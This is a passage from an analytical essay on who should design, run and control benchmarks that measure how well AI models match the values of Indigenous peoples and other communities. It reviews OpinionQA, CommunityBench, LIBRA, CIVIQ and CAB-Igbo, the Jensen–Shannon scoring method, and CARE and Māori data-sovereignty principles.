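Members who disagree with their leaders can also run tests. Suppose some younger members of the Nation think families have too much say over old recordings, and want to show that many others agree. If only the council may authorise a test of Sorrel River values, they need permission from the people they are arguing with. The Canadian policy recognises that Indigenous people "enjoy freedom of expression, as does any citizen", and may join research they find worthwhile. It does not require local engagement where a project is unlikely to affect their communities' welfare, but a published claim about what the Nation believes might well affect it. The policy also warns that research done in secret, or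 as a direct challenge to legitimate authority, can put vulnerable participants at risk and deepen rifts.

The Government of Canada notes that a community may itself support research done without its influence, because "scientifically defensible results" can strengthen its position in a negotiation. A company would find a bad score harder to dismiss if it came from a university with nothing to gain than if it came from a test the Nation's council had paid for.

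Another argument for this view is the time that negotiating agreements would take. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested AI models on material from 6,919 online communities. Negotiating an agreement with each community, at a week apiece, would have taken one person 133 years. Few teams would start such a project, and most of the communities would remain untested.

A more theoretical argument holds that group permission cannot work as intended. The bioethicist Eric Juengst made this argument about genetics in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998). He argued that geneticists study breeding populations, which nobody can identify before the research begins and which have no moral standing as groups. Researchers could ask a recognised social group to stand in for the population, but this would expose the group to risks that its permission could not prevent.

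The first half of this argument does not apply to benchmarks, because the Sorrel River Nation has a council and a membership, and it is exactly the group named in the test. The second half fits better. If a neighbouring people with similar stories and customs agreed to a test, readers would apply the results to the Sorrel River Nation too, whatever its council had decided. Juengst allowed that the problem might disappear if geneticists could work without targeting social groups. A value benchmark cannot avoid the problem that way, because it is about a named group.

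### Scoring models against opinion polls

The survey method behind many value benchmarks began with OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues took their questions from 15 American polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. One question asks how high a priority increasing education spending should be for the federal government. Of the Americans polled, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said the government should not do it. The researchers gave a model the same question and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter. They compared these probabilities with the percentages for the whole public and for each of 60 demographic groups.

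The researchers' formula penalises near misses less than wide ones, so if everyone in a poll says "a great deal", a model is penalised less for answering "a fair amount" than for answering "not at all". Each of the 60 groups was closer to overall American opinion than any of the nine models was. The researchers described their dataset as a probe of model behaviour. They warned against optimising models for it indiscriminately, since matching some groups perfectly would mean reproducing their racism.

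The same year, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to whole countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They also asked it how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. It assigned a probability of 73.9% to "morally unacceptable", an answer that only about 31% of Russians had given. This supports the case for open measurement, because the researchers needed only published polls to show that the model exaggerated Russians' disapproval.

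Neither dataset can separate the answers of a single Indigenous People. OpinionQA sorts respondents by race into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Other, so Cherokee and Navajo respondents have no category of their own. GlobalOpinionQA averages everyone in a country, so a Māori respondent's answers would count towards New Zealand's result and a Sámi respondent's towards Norway's. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides variation within a country and that it is unclear what to do when people within it disagree.

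Repeating such surveys would not solve the problem. The latest wave of the World Values Survey has more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). If the Sorrel River Nation lived in a country of 40 million, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in ten chance of including any of its 4,000 members. Researchers also discard very small groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used a question for a group only if more than 30 of its members had answered it. The rule is sensible, but a national survey would need about 300,000 respondents to include, on average, 30 people from the Nation.

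Making better use of individual answers could help where a survey records which people each participant belongs to. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared ten models with individual survey participants across Europe, gave each participant an alignment score, and averaged the scores within groups. The same calculation would work for the Sámi if a survey included enough Sámi participants and recorded that they were Sámi.

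### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

Many tests compare two sets of percentages with a formula called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. GlobalOpinionQA uses a version of it, as does *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how well models match public opinion in Asia. The idea is to average the community's answers and the model's, measure how far each lies from that average, and take the mean of the two results. If *p* is the community's share for an option, *q* the model's share, and *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, then

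**divergence = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)**

where Σ means adding up over all the options and ln is the natural logarithm. Identical answers give 0. Answers with no overlap at all give ln 2, about 0.693. The unit is called a nat.

Take a question with three options. The community splits 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model splits 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Option | Community *p* | Model *q* | Average *m* | *p* ln(*p*/*m*) | *q* ln(*q*/*m*) |
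|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.1079 | −0.0912 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.0446 | 0.0547 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.0405 | 0.0575 |
| **Sum (before rounding)** | | | | **0.0227** | **0.0211** |

The mean of the two sums is about 0.022 nats, which is a close match. Durmus and colleagues take the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, and subtract it from 1, so a higher score means a closer match. The same answers would score about 0.85 this way. Readers need to know which version the researchers used to interpret either number.

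A model can have a low divergence from a community without having learned anything about it. If a model gave each of the three options a third, its divergence from this community would be about 0.075. A model that put everything on option A, the community's favourite, would score worse, at about 0.117. Because the formula favours models that spread their answers across the options, a careful benchmark also checks whether the model picks the right favourite.

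### CommunityBench

Polls cover few groups, so Lin and Wei used Reddit, a website divided into thousands of discussion forums called subreddits. Their benchmark, published in January 2026, has 12,149 test items from 6,919 subreddits, with material from December 2020 to September 2025. *Handle with CARE* (2026), a paper about how online groups react to events and not about the CARE principles, calls this kind of work an emerging subfield.

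Lin and Wei never asked a member of any community a question. They built the benchmark from Reddit's records in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates and posts by bots, and kept only posts with at least ten comments.
2. They had a language model, GPT-4o, write a profile of each community. It summarised the 50 most popular posts into statements about shared values and worldview, and 20 top comments from each discussion into a description of how people there talk.
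3. They turned posts into questions and real comments into answer options, choosing comments that differed in mood and popularity. Each question has four options on average.
4. They estimated the community's preferences from votes. Reddit shows only a comment's net score, so 10 votes for and 5 against look the same as 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei estimated the hidden counts from the post's overall share of positive votes, smoothed them, and converted them into a percentage for each option.

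They then gave 17 models four tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | Read the profile and pick the option the community prefers | DeepSeek-V3, 40.3% correct |
| Preference distribution | Predict each option's share of support | DeepSeek-R1, divergence of 0.113 |
| Community-consistent generation | Write a reply in the community's manner | DeepSeek-R1, highest rating from three AI judges |
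| Community identification | Match a pattern of preferences to the right profile | GPT-4o, 84.3% correct |

Even the best result, 40.3%, is not impressive, since guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time and the weakest model scored 29.6% on the first task. However, all 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

Two of the other results are weaker than they look. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest divergence, but its most probable option was the community's favourite only 9.6% of the time. Hedging could produce both results. Lin and Wei repeated the community identification test without showing the models how much support each answer had. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%, so they had apparently recognised the communities by topic or wording, which does not require knowing what the members value.

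The reference answers have a similar weakness, because people vote for jokes as well as for opinions they share, and visitors to an open forum can vote alongside regulars. Lin and Wei call votes a scalable proxy and suggest adding moderators' records or a forum's explicit rules. They paid three human annotators to check the AI judges, but the annotators compared replies with the GPT-4o profile, so they would not have caught a mistake in GPT-4o's description of a community.

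On consent, Lin and Wei say only that the content was publicly available and that they collected it through Reddit's official interface. They told the annotators that some material might be sensitive and let them skip it, but they do not mention asking any forum's members or moderators for permission. Canadian policy, which does not bind a team in Shanghai, would probably not have required them to ask. According to Ambrose University's summary, the policy exempts research that relies only on public information from ethics review if there is no reasonable expectation of privacy. The policy does not require community engagement for such research either, although it urges researchers to seek culturally informed advice about possible harm to the source community.

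This omission matters little for a forum about keyboards. But if members of the Sorrel River Nation had a public forum, the same software would process it, and GPT-4o would summarise the Nation's values from the forum's popular posts. Members who had posted there to organise a fishing trip would become sources for a statement of their people's worldview.

### LIBRA and Māori

Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *LIBRA*, applied the same approach to New Zealand, which has a large Indigenous population. They wanted a local test of bias because existing tests mostly reflect American stereotypes. Their software searched 367,384 news articles and broadcast transcripts for sentences about social groups, defined by age, gender, ethnicity and five other traits. It made two variants of each sentence by replacing the word for the group. In an invented example, if an article said that Māori tenants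 had fallen behind on their rent, one variant would name another ethnic group and the other would use an irrelevant word instead. This produced 167,712 sets, each containing an original sentence and its two variants.

An unbiased model should assign equal probability to the original and the variant about another group. Pang and colleagues measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They compared two sets of the model's own outputs, so they needed no reference answers from Māori or anyone else. LIBRA therefore measures stereotyping and does not test whether a model shares a people's values. About 73% of LIBRA's sets concern age, and under 11%, or some 17,900, concern race or ethnicity. The paper gives no separate figure for Māori.

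The researchers also tested whether the models understood local words, many of them borrowed from Māori. When asked to continue a sentence beginning "My karani" ("my granny"), Llama 3 treated the word as a model or a car, and GPT-2 treated it as a cup of coffee. Llama 3 scored highest on the full list of local words, with 7.3 out of 100. The models were small and some were years old, but the test did find a real gap in their vocabulary. The results also affected the final ranking, because a model that understands no local words scores zero overall, however unbiased it is.

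The paper says little about Māori involvement in the work. One of its five authors, Chris Cunningham, is at Massey University's Research Centre for Māori Health and Development. "Local culture experts" reviewed the sentences, but Pang and colleagues do not name them or say whether any were Māori. They mention no agreement with an iwi (tribe) or any other Māori body. They record consent only from young people and their parents in a separate study, Our Voices, and used language from that study for an additional test.

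Under the Māori principles of algorithmic sovereignty, Pang and colleagues would have needed Māori agreement to build LIBRA and to use it. Someone who holds the open view would answer that the news articles used to build it were already public, and that the test exposed model failings that Māori have an interest in knowing about. Both points are fair, but LIBRA's stereotypes are those that appeared in New Zealand's news media, and a Māori panel might have listed others that journalists seldom print.

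### Small peoples and outside definitions

The main objection to letting anyone measure and publish is that the methods work worst for small peoples, whom outsiders are still free to define. The national surveys miss these peoples almost entirely. In CommunityBench, models were markedly less accurate for forums with few subscribers, and Lin and Wei conclude that alignment depends on how much data about a community is available. The test itself may explain part of this gap, because a small forum has fewer posts for GPT-4o to summarise and fewer votes to count, which may make the profile and the reference answers worse.

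A defender can reply that nobody would know about this pattern if researchers had needed thousands of permissions to look for it. A small community that suspects a model of misrepresenting it can now point to evidence that models do worse on communities like it. This evidence is useful in an argument with a developer, but the developer can't learn from it what the model gets wrong about the Sorrel River Nation.

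A defender could also say that small groups are not inherently harder to describe. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) found no link, across 22,837 pairs of a question and a subgroup, between a subgroup's size and how far its most popular answer led the next. A team could therefore get a usable result by asking several hundred members of the Nation, though the same lead would be less certain with only a few replies. But the members would have to cooperate, and the Canadian policy expects researchers to engage the community when they plan to draw conclusions about an Indigenous group. The open view therefore gives the most freedom in practice to researchers who work from old books and websites and learn the least from the people they describe.

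A defender of this view can answer the objection that outsiders are defining a people by pointing out that the Nation is free to publish a rival test. Because both tests are open, a journalist can run them side by side and report where the results differ. Automated methods like those behind LIBRA also make a rival test cheaper to build. This works if the Nation has someone to build the test and if developers pay attention to it. A developer with two tests available has a reason to quote the one on which its model does better.

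Meanwhile, developers may already have trained their models on the first test. Jo trained a small model on part of OpinionQA and cut its average distance from the public's answers from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. This kind of training would spread a wrong description of a people as readily as a right one, and under the open view their only remedy is to criticise the description after publication.

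A defender can answer part of this complaint by insisting on accurate labels. The student could report that a model scored 81 against answers drawn from 300 published interviews, and leave the Nation's name out of the title. Others could still check her work without mistaking it for the Nation's own account. But she would give up the attention that the Nation's name brings.

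## The view that communities should help design tests that researchers run

The shared-design view holds that the graduate student who built a test of Sorrel River values from published interviews should have visited the Nation and asked for help. Community members would supply the questions and judge the answers, and researchers would supply the method and independence.

Community members and researchers would each catch mistakes that the other group tends to miss. A member who read the university team's draft would probably have noticed the options missing from the question about the winter story. Members working alone might ask only their friends, or word a question so that the council's policy looks popular. Survey researchers know how to avoid both mistakes. The university also has engineers, who could run the test again each time a company released a new model.

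Some evidence suggests that local involvement improves tests. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests for language models, found that tests made with native speakers were clearly better than uncorrected machine translations.

Even if an AI model could write an equally accurate test, a community should still be involved because it is up to its members to choose how they are represented. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked blind people in Britain about pictures of braille notetakers, devices that commonly have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. Either kind of picture could be accurate, but the participants consistently preferred those with a braille keyboard, which emphasised their tactile culture and suited their campaigns for accessible technology.

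### Who chooses the questions

Johnson, Reddick and Smith's *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark* (December 2025) sets out a plan for CIVIQ, a test of how well models match the values and common knowledge of Black Americans. CIVIQ has no results yet. The researchers adapted the method of KorNAT, a 2024 benchmark of South Korean values, but rejected its national scope because a test of "American" values could erase Black culture.

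The team plans to collect about 1,500 topics from Black news outlets and from long-running disputes, such as those over reparations and school funding. A language model would draft questions from articles on each topic, and Black survey editors would revise them twice. Black historians and educators would guide a separate set of factual questions. The full survey would have 4,000 questions about values and 6,000 about knowledge. The team hopes for more than 6,000 respondents, each answering a small part.

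The team also wants to use ChatBlackGPT, a chatbot designed around Black culture and history, to help write the factual questions. One of the three researchers, Erin Reddick, works for ChatBlackGPT, and the team intends to test chatbots of this kind on the finished benchmark. A model could have an advantage on questions it helped write, so someone with no stake in the product should check them.

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues relied less on software in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026). Their benchmark, CAB-Igbo, came out in October 2026 and covers the culture of the Igbo, roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria. The team drew its 296 questions, in both English and Igbo, from Igbo community sources, and Igbo linguists and other native speakers checked every question.

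Most of the questions test cultural knowledge, such as what it means when a kola nut breaks into five pieces, but some come close to testing values. One concerns a proverb about sharing resources, first by extended family and then by nuclear family. One of the wrong answers divides everything into equal individual portions, and a model that chooses it has replaced an Igbo value with a Western one.

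In its Community-Aligned AI Benchmarks project, Aspen Digital asks the public more broadly what AI should be good at. It started with food security because hunger ranked among the public's top concerns in international polls, but only 3.6% of 13,592 AI projects for the UN's development goals addressed it. Under the plan, food-security practitioners and AI researchers would agree on what a benchmark should measure, developers would compete to build one, and a panel of experts from both fields would judge the entries.

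The contest had not yet taken place when Aspen Digital described it in 2025. The "community" in this project is close to the whole world, so the project offers little guidance on how one people could shape a test of its own values. In the early interviews, an Indigenous activist raised a concern about exploitation and also expressed a need for language support.

### Who judges the answers

In a study that appeared in April 2026, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues recruited 10 blind or low-vision people in Britain, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Researchers from each community chose two objects for it, including the guide cane and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala. In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs, or heard descriptions of them, and said which ones were fair to show the public.

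The researchers turned these comments into a checklist for each object. A guide cane, for example, must be long, with white sections and a tip, and must not be a wooden walking stick. An image had to meet every criterion to pass. When a researcher applied the checklists to 300 new images from five models, 40% of the guide canes passed and none of the racing boats did.

The team also tried GPT-4o as an automatic judge. It agreed with the researcher on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object, but it passed 17% of the boat images. It was often wrong about shapes, such as the boat's stern. When asked to write its own checklist for a braille notetaker, GPT-4o required a "display for visual feedback", which a blind user could not see.

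Uzor and colleagues found a similar weakness in written answers. They gave eight models the same 59 questions twice, once with answer options and once without. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its own explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% and 26.0%. These are old models and current ones may do much better, but the gap is a reason not to rely on multiple choice alone.

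Gemini 2.0 Flash then graded the other models' explanations. It agreed closely with the human judge about the quality of the language, but only slightly more than chance would predict about whether the cultural content was correct. The only human judge, a linguist and native Igbo speaker, gave every answer the same mark for accuracy as for richness. Another Igbo speaker might have been less strict or given the two different marks.

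*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a test of health advice in three Indian languages. Five unpaid civil-society organisations suggested topics and criteria, and fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions. The test used 23 paid human judges. Scores from two AI judges correlated only weakly with the human judges' scores, at about 0.13, but more strongly with each other, at about 0.40. So agreement between two AI judges is poor evidence that a community would agree with either.

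### When members disagree

The workshop participants disagreed among themselves on a third of the images. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues left the most disputed criteria out of their checklists, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. Uzor and colleagues changed or removed any question the native speakers could not agree on.

Both decisions made the tests easier to score. But Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that filtering out disagreement removes the cases that reveal a conflict of values. The Sorrel River question about the winter story might be filtered out, because no option had the support of half the members.

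CIVIQ would keep questions like this one and score them as KorNAT does. The model picks one option, and its score is the share of respondents who picked the same one. The scores reflect disagreement among respondents, but a model does best by always choosing the most common answer. In the Sorrel River example, 45% of members said the museum needed the council's agreement, so a model that chose that option would score 0.45. A model that chose each option as often as the members did would average 0.315, because it would sometimes choose an unpopular one.

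It also makes high scores impossible when opinion is divided. The best possible score on KorNAT's value questions was 0.450, below the 0.5 that Johnson, Reddick and Smith would treat as alignment with a community's majority. KorNAT's developers raised the maximum to 0.626 by merging the five answers into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". CIVIQ may do the same, but it would then no longer distinguish mild from strong agreement.

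### Which of these communities are Indigenous Peoples

The UN Declaration does not define Indigenous Peoples. UN bodies usually consider whether a people identifies itself as Indigenous, descends from societies that existed before colonisation, and keeps its own institutions and ties to its land. Māori clearly qualify. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology ethicist, lists the Declaration among the guiding principles of the job in *What is a Māori Data and Emerging Technology Ethicist?*

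Black Americans and blind people in Britain are not Indigenous Peoples in this sense. Neither are the residents of Kerala or Tamil Nadu as a whole, although both states have Adivasi (tribal) communities, many of which claim Indigenous status. The Igbo are a less clear case because they lived in the region long before British rule, and one separatist movement calls itself the Indigenous People of Biafra. But international bodies working in Africa mostly use the term for smaller, marginalised groups, such as hunter-gatherers and herders.

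These projects are therefore evidence about how shared design works, but not about whether it would satisfy an Indigenous people with its own research rules. No council can consent on behalf of all Black Americans or all blind people in Britain, so the researchers could only ask individuals for consent. A team working with the Sorrel River Nation could also ask its council.

### Mead's five tests

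An evaluation can consist of questions for people to discuss, without producing a score. The Māori scholar Sir Hirini Moko Mead devised five tests of this kind to help Māori reach a position on new issues, such as genetic engineering. Munn (2023) applied them to AI in *The five tests*.

| Test | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tapu (sacred or restricted) | Does the technology breach a restriction? | Facial recognition databases store images of the living and the dead together. |
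| Mauri (life force) | Does it strengthen or damage the life force of people and places? | A transplanted pig's heart may save a patient, but the pig dies. |
| Take-utu-ea (breach, response, resolution) | What would put a breach right? | A drug company compensates patients it failed to warn about side effects. |
| Precedent | Does a traditional story or past event offer guidance? | In one story, Tāne fetches three baskets of knowledge from the heavens, one of them harmful. |
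| Principles | Does it respect values such as kinship, hospitality and personal standing? | An app helps people stay in touch with their extended family. |

A flagrant breach of tapu can end the discussion at the first test, unless there are exceptional reasons to go on, whereas no single breach ends an evaluation based on an average score. Someone applying the tapu test to the Sorrel River benchmark would first ask whether the winter story belonged in it.

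Mead stressed that the tests lead to a position rather than the definitive one, and that different communities will reach different conclusions. Taiuru, who commented on a draft of Munn's article, applied the tests to an imagined sentient AI in *A Māori Cultural Perspective of AI Machine Sentience* and concluded that it should be treated like a person. A developer who wants to compare many versions of a model would find this kind of evaluation slow and hard to repeat.

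Munn does allow numbers. He describes the Mauri Model, which researchers first developed to judge water quality. Participants rate a project's effect on the ecosystem, the hapū (subtribe), the community and the family from −2 to +2, and decide how much weight each gets. In one case the weights were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A project that destroyed the mauri of the ecosystem (−2) and enhanced everything else (+2) would then still score above zero (−0.8 + 1.2 = +0.4). A community that cannot accept such a trade therefore needs, in addition to the formula, a question whose answer can stop the project whatever the score.

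### Auditing a benchmark's assumptions

In *Whose Facts Count?* (September 2026), Zahra, Sk. and Chung scored benchmarks, rather than models, for cultural narrowness. They examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers, and 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' responses. Their rubric gives up to two points for each of six faults, so a higher total is worse.

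| Fault | SimpleQA's average, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Depends on Western reference points | 0.15 |
| Depends on English-language archives | 1.00 |
| Demands a single indisputable answer | 0.29 |
| Credits individuals and ignores groups | 0.07 |
| Leaves out the Global South or views it through a colonial lens | 0.08 |
| Excludes oral or community knowledge | 0.18 |
| **Total, out of 12 (before rounding)** | **1.78** |

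SimpleQA has 128 questions about Colombia, and 117 of them ask when a municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced these 117 to a single contributor. The official dates do not cover Indigenous histories from before the Spanish arrived. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.41% of the benchmark concerns the Global South. In the Chatbot Arena sample, 76.3% of conversations were in English, while an estimated 25.9% of internet users use English.

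The rubric is less convincing. Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 questions drawing on oral traditions and other neglected knowledge, and these averaged 0.64 points. But they gave every SimpleQA question one point for depending on English-language archives, and gave none of their own questions that point. Without that item, the SimpleQA questions average 0.78, only slightly more than 0.64. Two people who scored a sample independently also agreed less than chance would predict on two of the six faults, even after discussing their differences. The counts of Colombian towns and English conversations are better evidence because they need little judgement.

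Zahra and colleagues also propose six questions that evaluators should be able to answer before they finalise a test:

1. Who will use the AI system, and does the benchmark represent their knowledge traditions?
2. Which languages do the prompts use, and how do they compare with the users' languages?
3. What does "correct" assume about knowledge?
4. Who wrote the questions, and what are their cultural, linguistic and disciplinary backgrounds?
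5. Which communities would pay the price if the benchmark gave a false picture of AI's abilities in their setting?
6. Have members of those communities reviewed the evaluation before anyone relies on it to deploy a system?

A university could answer yes to the sixth question, report that the community strongly objected, and still publish. Zahra and colleagues want governments to require a cultural audit before they approve AI systems for multilingual or Global Majority settings. That would give the review some force, but the government would still decide.

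### Participation without the power to stop a test

A defender of Indigenous data sovereignty would say that advising on a test does not satisfy Authority to Control, the CARE principle that recognises a people's right to govern its data. Researchers still made most of the important decisions in the projects described above.

| Project | Who chooses the questions | Who judges the answers | Who controls the result |
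|---|---|---|---|
| CIVIQ (planned) | Researchers, with Black editors, historians and educators | Black adults, whose survey replies set the standard for values | Researchers, under a "community data covenant" |
| Image checklists | Researchers choose the objects and participants suggest criteria | A researcher or GPT-4o | Researchers |
| CAB-Igbo | Researchers, with checks by native speakers | One Igbo linguist | Researchers, who plan an open release |
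| Aspen Digital (planned) | Food-security practitioners and AI researchers set requirements, and developers write the tests | Each winning benchmark would set its own method | The plan names no owner |

CIVIQ's covenant would offer some protection by forbidding anyone to use the data for predictive policing, immigration enforcement, credit scoring or tenant screening, and by requiring applicants for the full dataset to explain how their work benefits the community. But the plan does not name a community body that could reject an application or shut the benchmark down. Respondents could skip questions or leave the study, which would protect them as individuals but would not stop the test.

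Researchers who favour participation often make the same complaint. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues call their own workshops consultation, and acknowledge that such work can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or underpay participants. *Provocation* (2024), an essay about inclusion in generative AI, notes that many projects collect people's data without giving them ownership or control. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) states that "Participation Without Power Is Not Democratic". A company could also advertise a test as "designed with Sorrel River members", which would suggest the Nation's approval much more strongly than a student's solo project would.

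Supporters of shared design can reply that partial control now is better than none. Members of the Nation already use AI models, and if a few of them correct bad questions this year, that may do more good than a perfect agreement in ten years. Munn defends imperfect measures in a similar way, writing that "Perfect is the enemy of good". But he was answering the complaint that the tests were improvised and incomplete. He saw a more serious danger in companies borrowing Indigenous principles for prestige without real commitment.

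Participants may also have more power than their formal role suggests. *Provocation* describes "data leverage", the power contributors gain when developers depend on data that the contributors can withhold or redirect. If only Igbo speakers can reliably judge explanations of Igbo culture, they can refuse to judge the next model until the researchers agree to better terms. This leverage will shrink if AI judges improve, and it is weakest where researchers already have all the reference answers they need.

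The reply also depends on the assumption that the alternative to partial control is no control. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 AI projects in which affected people had some documented influence, and classified 39 as community-led. Only three involved co-governance, a form of shared control. The catalogue is not exhaustive and may include few benchmarks, but it suggests that communities can lead AI work when they have the resources. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes researchers who agreed on protocols for controlling language data and warned everyone handling it not to release it without authorisation. A university could accept similar terms for a benchmark.

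Partial control is easiest to defend where mistakes can be undone. Members can have a clumsy question about hospitality corrected in the next version of a test. But the power to advise is not enough when a test contains a restricted story, because nobody can recall the copies once the story is public.

With a full veto, the council could suppress an embarrassing score, and the researchers would lose the independence that made them useful. One compromise would be to let the council stop the project at any time until the researchers score the first model. The council could then keep a sacred story out of the test, but could not wait to see the results before deciding whether to stop the project. It would have to give up its right to withdraw later, which some nations would refuse to do.

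## Whether authority over data extends to claims about a model

The Sorrel River council may let the university finish its test and still dislike how the result is used. The company whose model scored 81 could put "aligned with Sorrel River values" on its website without ever having held any of the Nation's data. Under CARE's Authority to Control principle, Indigenous Peoples can determine how they are "represented and identified within data", in the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's wording. A slogan about a chatbot is not obviously "within data", so the principle would have to be read more broadly to cover it, though it applies much more easily to some other parts of the benchmark.

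### The reach of Authority to Control, part by part

The principle is strongest for questions that draw on restricted knowledge. CARE gives a people the lead on stewardship and access "especially in the context of Indigenous Knowledge", such as the winter story. Secrecy may not be the only concern. *Concepts to understand*, from New Zealand's intellectual property office (IPONZ), explains that it is offensive to Māori to associate something extremely tapu with something noa, or common. Its example is a cheese named after Papatūānuku, one of the most significant Māori ancestors. A Sorrel River family might likewise object to its winter story appearing in a multiple-choice test next to a question about a lost wallet, even if the test never left the university.

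But this authority only allows the council to have the question removed. If 20 of the 200 questions used restricted knowledge, the council could have those 20 taken out, and the model could still be scored on the other 180.

The principle covers who may hold, copy and reuse the records of members' answers, but not the opinions themselves. A member who told the university that the museum should publish the recording can still tell a journalist the same thing.

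The aggregated results (10%, 25%, 45% and 20% for the winter story) don't identify any individual, so privacy law tends not to cover them. New Zealand's Privacy Act protects individuals but not the rights of groups, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga*. CARE goes further. A table of what the Nation believes plainly represents a people within data, so under CARE the Nation has a good claim to check the table and contest its categories. It will have trouble enforcing that claim unless the university agreed to terms beforehand.

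Authority over scores is harder to establish, because scores describe the company's model. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote in its 2025 communiqué that data governance runs from conceptualisation through to "analysis, interpretation, sharing, and storage", and Māori algorithmic sovereignty explicitly covers outputs. But the argument that authority over the members' answers carries over to any score calculated from them is too broad. By the same reasoning, a people would have authority over a government's budget whenever the census figures behind it included the people's members.

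A score on a single question, however, can contain the Nation's data. Under the university's scoring rule, a model that always chose option A would score 10 on the winter-story question, and models that always chose B, C or D would score 25, 45 and 20. These scores are the percentages of members who chose each option. Anyone who could submit four such models and see the score for each question could therefore recover all the reference answers. This gives the council a good reason to restrict question-by-question scores, though an average over 200 questions reveals far less.

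Other parts of CARE favour disclosure. Under Collective Benefit, data can give peoples more insight into outside policies and programs that affect them. This supports the Nation's right to see all scores that anyone calculates from its data, but not a right to stop others from seeing them.

### Three statements about one model

The last part of a benchmark is the public claim, such as "aligned with Sorrel River values." That phrase could mean any of three things, and each needs a different justification.

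| Statement | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| "The model scored 81 on this test." | A correct measurement |
| "The model matches the Nation's values." | A valid test |
| "The Nation endorses the model." | An act of the Nation itself |

The statement about the score is true if the team ran the named version of the model on the stated questions and calculated the score correctly. The council's opinion does not affect whether the statement is true.

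To say that the model matches the Nation's values, the team also needs reasons to think its test measures them. The questions should cover the areas of life that members care about, in the languages they use. The 200 members should resemble the rest of the Nation. Even if the university had chosen them at random, the 45% figure for option C would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The scoring rule should distinguish a model that knows something about the Nation from one that does not.

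The university's rule fails this last requirement. A model that picked at random would choose each of the four options 25% of the time, so it would score 10 + 25 + 25 + 20 = 80 on the winter-story question. The company's model, which leaned towards "yes", scored 65. If members were divided in a similar way on the other questions, a model could average about 80 without any information about the Nation. The university could therefore report the score of 81 accurately and still have no grounds for saying that the model matches anybody's values.

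The council's judgement is strong but not conclusive evidence about whether a test is valid, because a council can be wrong about what its members think.

Endorsing a model is a decision that only someone with authority to act for the Nation can make, so no measurement can establish an endorsement. The Nation might refuse to endorse a model that scored 98 because the company trained it on old recordings without asking, or endorse one that scored 60 because the Nation's teachers find it useful and the company has promised to fix the faults.

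### Whether owning the data gives the sole right to certify

A defender of data sovereignty might argue that only the Nation may certify a model, because a certificate depends on the test, and the test depends on data the Nation owns.

Ownership is the first difficulty, because facts and aggregates are rarely anyone's property. Copyright can protect the wording of a question, but not the fact that 45% of members chose option C. The European Union recognises a separate right in databases, but it belongs to whoever invested in making the database, which in this case is the university.

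In 1991 six Māori claimants in New Zealand lodged the Wai 262 claim over who controls Māori knowledge and culture. The Waitangi Tribunal (2011) found that full Māori authority over taonga "will not always be possible" today, and that other New Zealanders' interests also count. Lai (2012) analyses the Tribunal's reasoning in *Māori Traditional Cultural Expressions and the Wai 262 Report*. The Tribunal considered exclusive possession of Māori knowledge "impossible", partly because nobody can make people forget what they have learned. It also thought that closing the knowledge off by law "would choke it", since cultures grow through contact with others.

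The Tribunal wanted the law to protect the relationship between knowledge and its kaitiaki, or guardians, and to weigh that relationship against other interests case by case. It did not conclude that outsiders may do as they like, and its recommendations depend on the kind of use. The Tribunal did not consider AI tests, so the last column of this table extends its reasoning to them.

| Kind of use | What the Tribunal recommended | Example for a benchmark |
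|---|---|---|
| Offensive or derogatory, in public | Anyone may complain, and the use may have to stop. | A test mocks a sacred story. |
| Commercial, of closely held knowledge | The user must consult the guardians, and sometimes needs their consent. | A company advertises its score on a test that includes the winter story. |
| Non-commercial, in public | No control, presumably unless the use is offensive. | A student publishes the score in a journal. |
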